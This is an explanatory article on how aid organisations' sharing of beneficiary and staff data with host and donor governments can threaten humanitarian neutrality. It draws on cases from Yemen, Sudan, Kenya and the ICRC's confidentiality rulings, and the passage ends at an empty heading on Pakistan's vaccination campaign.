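# Data sharing between aid organisations and governments: the risks to neutrality and the path to state surveillance

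## What is humanitarian neutrality, and what data do aid organisations hold?

Aid organisations keep records about the people they help, and governments often ask for those records. Some organisations hand them over willingly, and others do so because they would lose permission to work if they refused. The choice is hard because an organisation working in a war needs every side to believe it is not helping the others fight. Governments that host or fund the aid have their own reasons for wanting to know who receives it.

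Aid organisations collect a good deal of personal data even in an ordinary registration for food. In Gaza, families can sign up by phone for help from the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food agency, through a platform called People Portal. By WFP's count, over two million people have done so. *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (Goldberg and Loy, The New Humanitarian, 2026) reports that they give names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and a location. In South Sudan, families may also give fingerprints. Biometric Update's *IOM and WFP share biometric data to improve efficiency of aid* reports that WFP had already registered a million people there on a fingerprint system when it agreed to pool records with the International Organization for Migration (IOM), another UN agency.

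A government at war could use such a record to find a particular person or their relatives. A government could also use the same record for a routine task, such as checking that nobody draws two rations.

### The four principles

Most aid organisations judge a government's request for data against four principles: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. *Humanitarian Principles* (2023), published by OCHA, the UN office that coordinates emergency aid, traces them to the Red Cross. The first Geneva Convention declared military hospitals and ambulances neutral in 1864, but when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first wrote down a list of principles in 1921, it included impartiality and independence but not neutrality. According to *It's all relative* (Sharpe, 2023), the list had grown to seventeen by 1946, and the ICRC official Jean Pictet sorted it in the 1950s.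 In 1965 the whole Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, meaning the ICRC, the national societies and their federation, proclaimed the present seven principles. Other aid organisations then adopted the first four.

Humanity is the aim of preventing and relieving suffering wherever it occurs and protecting life and health. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, without regard to nationality, race, religion, class or politics, so shares may be unequal. The ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1996) describes how hard it is to persuade warring parties that the side with more suffering should get more aid. Impartiality also requires data, since aid organisations cannot put the worst-off first without knowing how many children a household has, who is ill, and what the household has already received.

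Neutrality means not taking sides in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement abstains "in order to continue to enjoy the confidence of all". The ICRC distinguishes military from ideological neutrality. Military neutrality rules out anything that could make it easier for one party to fight. The ICRC's examples of breaches include hiding weapons in a hospital and flying reconnaissance in an aircraft that carries the red cross. Reconnaissance is the breach closest to data sharing, because the flight provides only information. Ideological neutrality means staying out of disputes in which the organisation would lose the trust of part of the population by taking a position. Staff may hold any opinions, provided they behave neutrally.

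Even if an aid organisation behaves neutrally, the parties to a conflict may interpret its actions differently. The ICRC gives the example of feeding destitute people whom a government has gathered into camps. Rebels may see the food as support for a policy of emptying the countryside of civilians, whatever the aid workers intended.

Independence is the freedom to decide whom to help and how, regardless of any government's political, military or economic aims. For the Red Cross, this includes refusing money that a donor offers only for people of a particular ethnic group or political affiliation, and never appearing to be an instrument of government policy.

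The UN adopted the principles in two steps. Resolution 46/182 of 1991, the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, requires aid to follow humanity, neutrality and impartiality, but not independence. Sharpe explains that people then understood independence as autonomy from states, and an organisation made up of states had no use for it. The member states added it in resolution 58/114, the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2003), which defines it as "the autonomy of humanitarian objectives" from the political, economic, military or other objectives of anyone else in the area. Under this definition, an agency that answers to governments can still be independent if it keeps its reasons for giving relief separate from theirs.

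The 1991 resolution also gives host governments grounds to ask for data about aid recipients. It says that aid should come with the consent of the affected country, whose government has the primary role in organising and coordinating it. A ministry that asks a UN agency who is receiving food can therefore cite the same resolution the agency cites when it refuses to answer.

### Neutrality and independence

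Neutrality concerns how an organisation behaves towards opposing sides, while independence concerns who makes its decisions. People often confuse the two, but an organisation can have one without the other. Sharpe notes that Oxfam's humanitarian principles are limited to impartiality and independence. Oxfam can therefore criticise a warring government without breaking its own rules, as long as it makes that decision itself. Conversely, a relief body controlled by a ministry might treat everyone even-handedly for years, at least until the ministry comes into conflict with someone.

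Damage to an organisation's independence tends to damage its neutrality too. The ICRC gives the example of a national society in which the government appoints most of the leaders. That society has lost its independence and will struggle to stay neutral, because it is badly placed to refuse when the government wants it to take a side. A loss of neutrality can also reduce independence. If an organisation gives one army the names of the people it has registered in a contested town, the opposing force may find out and bar the organisation from its territory. The organisation can then work only where the first army lets it, which gives that army a large say in whom it helps. The Code of Conduct that the Red Cross and a group of NGOs agreed in 1994 treats gathering sensitive information for governments as a matter of independence, though in wartime it is also a matter of neutrality.

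Neutrality is the most disputed of the four principles, Sharpe writes, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, considered dropping it before deciding to keep it. The 1994 code asks signatories not to use aid to further a political or religious standpoint, but leaves them free to hold and express one. An organisation that rejects neutrality still has reason to guard its records, because it can't deliver aid impartially if frightened people stay away from its clinics.

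### Who holds the records

Sharpe argues that the principles do not bind every organisation in the same way, because their legal force depends on where each organisation got them. The protection of records also varies, because what a government can lawfully demand depends a great deal on who holds them.

A non-governmental organisation (NGO) has the weakest position. It must obey the law of the country where it works, which may make registration conditional on reporting to a ministry, and the law of the country where it is based, and these can conflict. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts transfers abroad and covers organisations established in the EU even when they handle the data elsewhere. A Danish NGO whose host government orders it to hand over a list of patients may therefore have to break one law or the other. A charity that shelters migrants in its own country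 is subject to only one legal system, but the authority that wants its list of migrants may be part of that system.

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN immune from legal process and its archives inviolable wherever they are. A court in a state that has joined the treaty cannot properly order the World Food Programme (WFP) or the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) to open its database. But the treaty doesn't stop an agency from agreeing to share its data. It also gives little protection to a local NGO that registers people on a UN agency's behalf and keeps copies of the data on its own laptops.

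The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but states gave it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, including visiting prisoners of war. Agreements with many host states give it immunities like those of an international organisation. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former ICRC employee as a witness, and the rules of the International Criminal Court treat the ICRC's confidential information as privileged. The reasoning is that authorities would not let ICRC delegates into prisons if what they saw there could later be used as evidence.

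National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies do not share this status, although they use the same emblems. They are auxiliaries to their governments in humanitarian work and are subject to national law. The Movement's statutes also require them to keep their autonomy, which is in tension with their auxiliary role. A person who gives a name to someone in a red cross vest may not know which Red Cross organisation that worker represents.

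### What the records contain

Beneficiary data are records about people who receive or apply for aid. A name on a food list shows that someone is in the area and in need, and a medical file reveals much more. *Governing Data* (Fast, 2023), an essay on sharing humanitarian health data, describes how health workers in the West African Ebola epidemic passed patients' details around in Google documents and emails because nothing else was fast enough. Patients were facing discrimination and violence at the time, and Fast argues that the files could have led attackers to them, but does not claim that this happened.

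Staff data are an organisation's records on its employees. They show which local residents work for a foreign organisation and, if they include addresses and next of kin, how to reach their families.

Biometric data are measurements of the body used to recognise a person, such as fingerprints, iris scans or face images. A fingerprint match can show that a woman at a checkpoint registered in a camp two years earlier under a different name. Unlike a phone number, her fingerprints cannot be changed after a leak.

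Location data caused a dispute in Syria, where attackers repeatedly hit health facilities and some facilities moved underground. According to Fast, some health organisations refused to share the coordinates of their sites for fear that an attacker would use them as a target list. The argument for sharing was that hospitals have legal protection in war, and that anyone who had received the coordinates could not later claim ignorance. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is better depends on whether the attacker cares about being caught.

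Aggregate data, meaning totals with no names attached, can still endanger a group. Fast warns that even aggregated mobile phone records reveal where a population is moving, which is enough for anyone who wants to intercept the group. Aid agencies have good reasons to want the same information. When WFP pooled its South Sudan register with that of the International Organization for Migration, WFP's country director told Biometric Update that one benefit was being able to track people's movements if they were displaced again.

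Metadata are details about a message or payment, such as who sent it, when and where, but not its content. The internet address a form was submitted from can reveal where the person was when they filled it in, even if the form is anonymous.

Combining several of these kinds of data can often reveal more than any one of them contains. *A paucity of privacy*, an early warning from the London campaign group Privacy International, compares aid data that reach a state to jigsaw pieces it can use to monitor a person's life. A family that gave its information to get food may never learn that anyone has combined it with other data.

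### SCOPE and the scale of registration

WFP helped 120.9 million people in 80 countries in 2025, according to its *Annual Performance Report for 2025*. It manages their identities in a global system called SCOPE. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025), an internal audit, describes how the system works. Staff register households in one application, and a separate identity database handles biometric checks. SCOPE calculates each household's entitlement from its size, the contents of the food basket and the number of days the ration must cover. It then sends the entitlement to a handheld device at the distribution point, and the device logs the collection. SCOPE therefore holds names and, over time, builds up a record of who came for food and who did not.

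WFP is extending SCOPE. In June 2023 it paused food aid across Ethiopia after allegations that people were diverting the food, and it then built a version of SCOPE that tracks sacks of grain as well as cash. By May 2025 it was running 70 percent of its food distributions in Ethiopia through SCOPE with biometric verification, and was introducing the new version in seventeen more countries, among them Afghanistan, Myanmar, Sudan and South Sudan. As a safeguard, DOTS, a platform that combines data from the agency's systems, accepts only data that do not identify anyone, which limits how far personal details spread within WFP. The auditors noted that WFP therefore cannot use DOTS to find out why a particular household's food went missing and must do that matching in other software.

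A 2021 audit found 63.8 million identities in SCOPE, of which WFP was actively managing only about 20 million. Roughly two-thirds of the records therefore belonged to people outside its active caseload. The total has probably grown since, but Goldberg and Loy still had to rely on the 2021 figure in June 2026.

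## Why do governments want the data, and why do organisations share it?

WFP keeps tens of millions of records, mainly so that food reaches the right families. Governments that ask for such records can usually give a similar reason. Some of these reasons are good, and an organisation that refuses every request will sometimes refuse one that the people it helps would want granted.

### Host authorities

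A host authority is the government or armed group that controls the territory where people receive aid. It bases its claim to the records first on sovereignty. Most people on an aid list are usually its own citizens, the UN General Assembly's 1991 resolution gives the host government the leading role in coordinating relief, and the government will still be there when the aid organisations leave. It may also know that those organisations report to foreign governments. Westphal and Meier (2020), in *Research on the Specific Risks or Constraints Associated with Data Sharing*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, describe two cases where host governments asked organisations why they shared data on the country's citizens with foreign governments but not with the host government. An organisation could answer that a distant donor is less likely to arrest anyone on the list,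 which is often true but hard to say to a ministry whose permission it needs.

Host authorities also want to screen people for security reasons. Fighters sometimes live in refugee camps and collect rations there, which endangers the other residents as well as the state. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed war crimes or serious non-political crimes, and a government can't apply that rule without knowing who has arrived.

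The same convention obliges states to issue identity papers to refugees who have no valid travel document. Without papers, a refugee may be unable to rent a room, open a bank account or get past a checkpoint. If UNHCR has already registered everyone in a camp, the quickest way for the government to print the cards is to use UNHCR's data, which saves thousands of people from queuing again. When emergency aid runs out, a ministry that takes over cash payments to poor families also needs to know who they are and how much they have been getting. If the aid agency does not share its list, some families may lose their income on the day of the handover.

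The objection is that none of these tasks needs the whole file, and a ministry that receives it for one purpose can use it for another. An identity card requires a name, a photograph and a date of birth, but not a record of where the holder collected food for the past two years. Organisations in Syria told Westphal and Meier that many men who had left government-held areas to avoid conscription feared their data would reach the government. A list shared for printing identity cards could also have been used to find them.

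### Donor governments

Donor governments have to explain their spending to parliaments, auditors and voters, and aid sometimes goes missing, as it did in Ethiopia before WFP paused deliveries in 2023. When an armed group takes a share of the food, the donor is feeding one side of the war, and US law makes it a crime to give material support to a listed terrorist organisation. A donor can therefore argue that checking recipients protects neutrality, because an organisation that doesn't know who is eating its food cannot honestly promise that it isn't supplying an army.

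Fast (2022), in *Data Sharing Between Humanitarian Organisations and Donors*, adds that individual officials in some donor governments are legally liable for compliance on fraud. She also found a reason for data requests other than suspicion. Many donors require figures by sex, age and disability, and one official told her the aim was to make partners collect the figures and think about them when designing projects. An organisation that must report how many disabled people it fed has to find out whether disabled people can get to the distribution point.

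In places too dangerous for their own staff, donors often hire third-party monitors, firms that check aid projects independently. *Data sharing and third-party monitoring in humanitarian response* (Diepeveen, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) examines these firms in Somalia. Some funders told the researchers that monitoring gives recipients a say about the aid they get. Monitors need personal data to find recipients and ask them, for example, whether the food arrived. Local interviewers bear much of the danger, and one was afraid to report that leaders were siphoning off cash transfers.

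### What the organisations gain

Shared registers can spare people from answering the same questions repeatedly. Interviewers in Somalia told Diepeveen and colleagues that people were tired of surveys that changed nothing in their lives, and the study found that incompatible datasets add to the repetition. Registers can also help limited aid reach more people by preventing duplicate claims. *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* (Clausen and Martins, 2021) notes that in April 2021 aid agencies there were reaching only half of the 16 million people they aimed to feed each month, so when someone drew a ration twice, another person went without. Many Yemenis have no identity documents, and a fingerprint lets them prove who they are after fleeing to another district. In Uganda, according to NextBillion's *Biometrics and Aid*, re-registering refugees with biometrics restored confidence in a relief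 programme after allegations of fake registrations.

Most of these gains come from aid organisations sharing data with one another and don't require a government to see the data. Organisations that give data to a government mainly get money or permission to work in return.

### How governments apply pressure

Organisations are not always free to weigh these arguments. A host authority can hold up an organisation's registration, visas or travel permits, and the organisation may never learn whether its refusal to share data was the cause. Israel has gone further and made lists of staff a condition of registration. Authorities also seek data without the organisation's agreement. Westphal and Meier heard of officials pressing local employees, who have families in the country and no foreign passport, to hand over details of vulnerable people. In some countries the law requires the companies that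 distribute cash or electronic vouchers to share recipients' data with the government. A UN agency's immunity may not cover the copy of the list held by such a company.

Donors obtain data through grant conditions. Fast found that contracts often contain clauses that entitle the donor or its auditor to examine all documents at any time, but don't specify which data this covers. An auditor could read such a clause as covering patients' names. Several NGOs told Westphal and Meier that they had little choice but to comply, and some feared that even asking why a donor wanted the data would count against them. Others had refused requests, and some had given up funding rather than comply. According to Fast's interviewees, the ICRC and UN agencies are best able to refuse, and NGOs have the least leverage. Small local NGOs have a further incentive to agree. One interviewee told Westphal and Meier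 that Syrian NGOs might hand over whatever a monitor asked for because they hoped it would give them an advantage over competitors.

Vetting is a grant condition that applies to named people. Before the United States releases certain grants, the applicant must list its "key individuals", the directors and managers who will control the money, on a form with details such as their dates of birth and identity numbers. Officials compare the entries with public sanctions lists and with government databases that the applicant can't see. An organisation can lose its grant if they find a match. USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, vetted partners this way in the West Bank and Gaza, among other places. Officials vet these people because a charity whose treasurer belongs to an armed group can move a lot of money before any monitor notices.

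This kind of vetting covers data on staff, not beneficiaries, though the staff often work outside the organisation that signed the grant. Several organisations told Westphal and Meier that donors received the names of their local partners' employees for screening. Requests to screen aid recipients seem to be rarer. Two organisations said they had refused such requests. One donor official had heard of other donors making them, but every donor official in the study denied making any themselves. Donors can also require screening without asking for the data. For example, the counter-terrorism clause in USAID's Nigerian grants, which aid workers questioned in 2019, did not require grantees to send personal details to Washington.

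### What the donor studies found

In September 2020 the Swiss government, the ICRC and OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data began a dialogue with donors and aid organisations about these requests. The dialogue later produced a set of principles for donors. The organisers commissioned both Westphal and Meier's study and Fast's.

Westphal and Meier interviewed 35 aid workers and ten donor officials about Bangladesh, Nigeria and Syria from 2016 onwards. They found that donors mostly receive group data, such as the number of girls under five in a district, and rarely names. But one donor in Bangladesh asked for the details of a sample of recipients for spot checks, and another donor required organisations to tell a different agency in its government about people suspected of claiming too much aid. Organisations also routinely gave recipients' contact details to third-party monitoring firms. The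 donors said they never got identifying data back from those firms, but the organisations knew little about what the firms did with the contact details.

The interviews produced one concrete case in which sharing data with a donor harmed an aid recipient. A donor agency tweeted sensitive details about a woman in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, including her location, and her family had to move to another camp in case the authorities identified her. No interviewee could give an example of a donor's military or intelligence service using aid data, but many feared it, and one organisation withheld map coordinates for that reason.

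One case in 45 interviews does not show how often such harm occurs. Each country had only five participating organisations, one fewer than the researchers' minimum. Aid workers generally did not know what donors did with the data, and any use by intelligence services would be secret. Westphal and Meier had also planned to test whether someone could identify individuals from the group data, even without names, but they could not get enough datasets. The aid workers' belief that the totals were safe therefore remained an assumption.

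The interviewees worried more about host governments than about donors. The Bangladeshi authorities reportedly used data they had received by accident to choose Rohingya refugees, members of a Muslim minority from Myanmar, for resettlement on the island of Bhasan Char. The case fell outside the study's scope because no donor was involved, but it is much closer than the tweet to the harm people fear.

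Fast analysed 77 documents, including contracts, reporting templates and data policies, and then interviewed 27 people from six donor governments and eleven aid organisations between June and November 2021. All of them worked centrally, usually at headquarters. She found that donors' formal requests were mostly for totals, although compulsory reports of fraud or misconduct could name people. Donors also made informal requests, some of them for recipients' names and phone numbers. Requests for individual records came up in cash programmes, case management and third-party monitoring. Fast calls the evidence that donors requested such records for counter-terrorism checks anecdotal.

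Donors did not always use the data they received. One official described ticking a box to confirm that it had arrived, and another said it came as PDF and Word files that nobody could combine. This makes misuse by the aid ministry less likely, but it also weakens the case for collecting the data at all. The donors in Fast's research did not know of any intelligence agencies asking for aid data, and one said it would be strange if they did. This is only partly reassuring, because an aid official would not necessarily know about such requests.

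Organisations sometimes share more data than anyone has asked for. Fast heard of one local partner that sent sensitive personal data unprompted, explaining that it always shared everything with its donors. Large aid organisations also collect extra detail from their local partners in case a donor asks for it, though often none does.

### The dispute over biometrics in Yemen

By 2019 the Houthis, an armed movement aligned with Iran, held Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the north. They were fighting a government backed by a Saudi-led coalition. WFP planned to feed around 12 million Yemenis that year, at about $175 million a month. *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) traces the dispute over control of aid to December 2018, when WFP discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting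 food.

WFP wanted to register recipients by iris scan, fingerprint or face image, as it was already doing in government-held areas. In early April 2019 Houthi leaders asked it to stop. People familiar with the talks said the leaders had realised the system would bypass Sanaa's supervision.

Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior Houthi leader, argued that WFP was breaking Yemeni law by insisting on controlling the data. The authorities wanted the Social Welfare Fund, a state agency in Sanaa, to run the registration. Al-Houthi said they had offered alternatives, including cards for recipients and cash instead of food. He also noted that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the states leading the war against the Houthis. Clausen and Martins report that the Houthis also suspected WFP of being a front for intelligence work. This suspicion was easier to believe because WFP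 had just become a partner of Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose customers included intelligence agencies.

Any government might object to a foreign body holding its citizens' fingerprints, but WFP needed the register to check whether the Houthi authorities were diverting food. If those authorities had run the register, the people under suspicion would have controlled the check.

In June 2019 WFP stopped general food aid in Sanaa city. WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* reports that this affected 850,000 people and that feeding programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers continued. An International Crisis Group analyst said in Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* that "civilians have been on the losing end" both before and after the decision.

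The two sides signed a deal on 3 August. Under the terms set out in WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019), WFP would register nine million people in Houthi areas on a smartcard system, bring in the staff and equipment it needed, and introduce cash payments once biometric registration was complete. According to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019), food would return to Sanaa before registration began. That was kinder to the people there, but WFP gave up its main source of pressure in return for written promises.

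The promises did not hold up well. Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* reported that the system was still not running in Houthi areas eight months after the suspension. By 2021 WFP had registered more than 1.6 million people in the government-held south. For the north, Biometric Update described a compromise in which the registration devices would stay offline and WFP would store the data in a secure server room inside Yemen. This would have kept the data in the country, which the Houthis could reasonably ask for, without giving them control of it.

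The argument over who should get food and who should hold the list went on for years. In December 2023 WFP paused general food aid across northern Yemen. Lynch (2023), in *Charities blast World Food Programme plan to halt Yemen food aid*, reported that the United States froze wheat deliveries in support of the agency, while more than twenty Yemen-based charities objected. An evaluation published by WFP (2025) names differing expectations about data sharing and control, political sensitivities and poor access among the obstacles to updating the lists. The old lists left out newly displaced people, while other households stayed on for years without anyone checking their need. A pilot of the new lists worked in a few areas in 2024, but WFP was unable to extend it. The evaluators also concluded that the long pause had damaged perceptions of WFP's neutrality.

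WFP suspended its work in the north again in August 2025 after the Houthis detained 38 of its employees. Hallam (2026), in *WFP stops operations definitively amid Houthi threats*, reported that WFP was ending the contracts of its remaining 365 staff there, and that the Houthis had accused UN workers of spying without offering evidence. The 38 were still in detention in spring 2026 (WFP, 2026). None of these accounts links the detentions to the biometrics dispute or describes either side using WFP's register against anyone, and the documented harms are the stolen food and the missed rations.

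### Health data in exchange for health aid

In late 2025 the United States began to seek data from governments directly. After dismantling USAID, the Trump administration offered countries multi-year agreements to fund work on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and disease outbreaks. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, shows that 36 countries, most of them African, signed between December 2025 and October 2026. The State Department has published several of the main texts but not the data-sharing agreements that go with them.

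Public Citizen's *"America First" Global Health Agreements* compares nine signed agreements with the American template. Under the template, the United States has access to data for 25 years, solely to audit and monitor the funded work, and failure to share could end the agreement. The funding lasts five years at most, so it is hard to see why auditing it should need 25 years of access. Most governments whose terms are known negotiated a shorter period, in some cases five, seven or ten years, and two of the nine agreements include added wording that makes termination a last resort.

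Some governments refused US health aid deals. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that Zimbabwe walked away in February 2026 and Ghana in April. The article was written for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in American setbacks. The head of Ghana's data protection commission told Xinhua that ten US entities would have had access to health datasets and the systems behind them without Ghana's prior approval. Zambia shelved its deal in May, after Washington tied it to a minerals pact, but signed in October.

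Kenya was the first country to sign, and petitioners challenged its agreement in court. According to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, they argued that the deal breached Kenya's privacy and data protection laws by allowing broad foreign access to health data. One petitioner, a consumer group, added that Kenyan courts would have no power to recall data once it was abroad. On 8 December 2026 the High Court nullified the agreement, under which Washington had pledged $1.6 billion and Kenya about $850 million. Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) reports that the judge found the process had violated Article 10 of the constitution, which sets out national values such as public participation. According to allAfrica's *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026), the court also found the safeguards for medical data inadequate. The government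 said it would appeal, and the health minister urged patients to keep taking their medicine. The petitioners' case rested on harm they feared, such as the exposure of patients' HIV status, not on a leak that had already happened.

These agreements bind governments, but an NGO that runs a clinic may still have to supply the data even though it hasn't signed one. Clinics commonly report to the health ministry, and the Kenyan deal included money to speed up the national rollout of electronic medical records. If an NGO's nurses type patient files into a national system, the ministry can share them under an agreement that neither the nurses nor the patients have seen. The NGO could offer the ministry totals instead of patient files, but a clinic that depends on the ministry for its drugs is in a weak position to insist on this.

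The change in funding may matter to patients even if American officials never look at their records. ISS Africa's *Trump's African health strategy falters* notes that the strategy is partly meant to wean countries off health aid from NGOs by paying governments directly. Some patients, including gay men in countries where sex between men is a crime, prefer an NGO's clinic because the state does not run it. If the money moves to the ministry and the clinic closes, those patients will have to give their names to the government or go without treatment.

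## How can supplying data cost an organisation its neutrality?

An organisation that gives a ministry its list of aid recipients can suffer for it even if the ministry only uses the list to print ration cards. The argument that sharing data endangers neutrality has four steps:

1. Records about people and places are useful to armies and police.
2. Giving those records to one side in a conflict therefore helps that side.
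3. The other side can't check what the organisation gave, so it may treat every aid worker as an informant.
4. It then blocks roads or arrests staff, local people learn to avoid the clinic, and aid stops reaching those who need it.

Any of these steps can fail. A record may have no military value, or the other side may never hear about it. The other side may also accuse aid workers of spying even when they have supplied no data.

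### What a register is worth to an army

A government usually knows a good deal about its own citizens, but it knows least about refugees, newly displaced people and towns it no longer controls, which are the people and places aid organisations register. A commander can learn little from a total, such as the tonnes of wheat a district needs. A household list can show which families arrived last month from rebel territory, and which women registered as heads of household because their husbands were away, perhaps fighting.

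Whether handing over such a list breaches neutrality depends on what the recipient could foreseeably do with it. Under the ICRC's test, anything that could make it easier for one party to fight is a breach of military neutrality. An aid worker who tells one army where the other has parked its artillery fails that test, and may also lose civilians' legal protection from attack. The ICRC's 2009 guidance treated passing on tactical targeting information as direct participation in hostilities. At the other extreme, a social ministry might use a list to take over cash payments in a peaceful province, which helps nobody fight. Most requests fall between these two cases, because the ministry and the army belong to the same government and the organisation can't see what passes between them.

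An organisation can sometimes avoid breaching neutrality by giving the same data to every side. Aid organisations often send the coordinates of their hospitals to all the warring parties, which is not partisan, although it may be unwise. But the same data can help one side more than another. If thousands of people have fled a town, a list of their new addresses is far more useful to the armed group that drove them out than to that group's enemies.

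### What the other side can't see

Copying a database leaves no trace that a government's opponents could inspect, and data agreements are often confidential. A rebel commander therefore learns almost nothing when an organisation denies sharing its records, because an organisation that had shared them would deny it too.

The commander also has more to lose by trusting an aid organisation that is informing the enemy than by expelling an innocent one. Misplaced trust could bring an air strike on the commander's own position, while a wrongful expulsion mostly hurts civilians, who may have no way to hold the commander responsible. A small suspicion can therefore be enough for expulsion, and it can easily spread to other organisations, since a fighter at a checkpoint may not know which agency a white Land Cruiser belongs to.

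A perceived breach of neutrality can do as much damage as an actual one. An organisation can end an actual breach by no longer sharing the data, but it has no simple way to disprove a false accusation. The best it can do is adopt rules in advance that make the accusation harder to believe, and follow them long enough for the parties to notice.

### The 1994 rule on gathering information

The IFRC and ICRC prepared the *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* in 1994 with the backing of large charities such as Oxfam and Catholic Relief Services. Under its fourth principle, signatories promise never to let anyone use them or their employees to collect politically, militarily or economically sensitive information for a government or any other body, if that information may serve purposes that are not strictly humanitarian.

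The promise is broad in some ways. It covers negligence as well as intent, so a manager who never asks why a donor wants map coordinates could break it. It applies to every government, including the one that funds the project. An accuser doesn't have to prove that anyone misused the information, only that it "may" serve another purpose.

The rule also has gaps when applied to modern registers. Signatories promise not to gather sensitive information for governments, but an organisation that registers families for food and later hands over the list could argue that it gathered the list to distribute food. A list of hungry families is also not obviously political or military information, although it becomes so once an army is looking for those families. An organisation could even cite the ninth principle, which commits signatories to openness with donors and proper monitoring of distributions,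 to justify sharing the same data.

Only the organisations that accept the code enforce it. It also doesn't bind UN agencies, which hold some of the largest registers. Recommendations to them appear only in an annex, along with those to host and donor governments.

### Why the ICRC stays out of court

The ICRC applies a stricter rule to itself. Its delegates raise what they see in prisons and camps only with the authorities in charge, and do not share it even with courts that have no stake in the war. Employees sign a pledge of discretion that still binds them after they leave. The ICRC publicly criticises only major and repeated violations, in general terms and without naming the people responsible.

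The confidentiality rule that allows the ICRC to visit prisons can also withhold evidence from people who could use it. In October 1942 the ICRC's governing committee decided against a public appeal about the Nazi persecution of civilians, and later ICRC leaders have described the organisation's conduct towards the Jews as a failure.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to consider this risk to neutrality in the Simić case. Prosecutors wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter who had approached them and was willing to testify. The interpreter had accompanied delegates to detention sites in Bosanski Šamac, in northern Bosnia, and to an exchange of civilians. According to ICTY (1999), the prosecutors argued that the ICRC had not proved testimony would harm its work, and they offered seven measures to keep the testimony secret. The ICRC replied that the content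 of the evidence would reveal its origin, and that even a suggestion of cooperation would do grave damage. Years earlier, the ICRC had warned national societies that a warring party might perceive cooperation with war-crimes trials as taking a stand against that party.

The ICRC conceded that nobody could fully verify its prediction, because its staff did not testify. The nearest precedent was at Nuremberg in 1946, when three delegates gave written answers to questions from the defence. The ICRC therefore relied on the testimony of people who had seen it work. General Sir Rupert Smith, who commanded UN forces in Bosnia in 1995, believed that the Bosnian Serbs had agreed to the evacuation of civilians from the enclave of Žepa that year because they saw the ICRC as independent. He thought most of the civilians would probably have died otherwise. A senior ICRC official described four occasions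 when suspicion about its neutrality had arisen, and warned that locally recruited employees were especially exposed to reprisals.

The judges said they could not examine these claims in full, but they found them convincing enough. They ruled that the 188 states that had ratified the Geneva Conventions had accepted the ICRC's way of working, and that customary international law gave it a right not to disclose the information. The tribunal therefore did not weigh that right against the value of the evidence. The ICTY later noted that only a majority of the judges had found the right to be unqualified. The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that the interpreter should not testify but wrote a separate opinion. The ruling gives the ICRC strong legal protection, but it is weaker evidence that testimony would have closed prisons to its delegates.

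The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, wrote a similar protection into its rules. Under Rule 73, information that the ICRC obtains through its work is privileged, and its present and former employees don't have to disclose it unless the ICRC waives the privilege or has already made the information public. If the judges think the information is very important to a case, they must consult the ICRC, but they cannot overrule it. A freed prisoner can still testify about what happened in the prison, because the rule doesn't cover the same facts when they come from another source.

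Other organisations have no such automatic exemption. A charity can ask the Court to protect a particular confidential relationship, such as one between doctor and patient, but the judges decide whether to do so. A government that suspects a medical charity of supplying evidence to the Court can therefore point out that the charity could be legally required to do so.

### Sudan's expulsions in 2009

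On 4 March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, for war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. Within hours the Sudanese government began expelling 13 foreign NGOs, including CARE, Oxfam, the International Rescue Committee and two national sections of Médecins Sans Frontières. It also closed three Sudanese organisations. Officials accused the NGOs of passing information to the Court. The UN estimated that the expelled organisations had been delivering about half of the aid in Darfur.

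The organisations denied the accusation, and the government published no convincing evidence for it. But it was easy to believe, because the Court's investigators had not worked inside Darfur and had gathered much of their evidence from witnesses abroad. Aid workers had also spoken publicly about the violence. In 2005 the Dutch section of MSF published a report on rape victims its clinics had treated, and the authorities briefly arrested two of its managers. They asked for evidence, but MSF refused to hand over patients' details.

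Withholding data did not protect MSF from being accused of spying. It had a policy of not cooperating with the International Criminal Court, but Sudan expelled it anyway. Later in 2009, CARE, Mercy Corps and Save the Children returned to Sudan through sister organisations with slightly different names, which would be surprising if the government sincerely believed they were spies. The timing of the expulsions suggests that Bashir's government wanted to punish foreigners for the warrant against him, and it could reach the aid organisations but not the judges.

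Sudan's case is therefore good evidence that an organisation accused of informing can lose its access, leaving civilians cut off from aid. It does little to show that supplying data causes such accusations, because nobody established that the NGOs had supplied any.

### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

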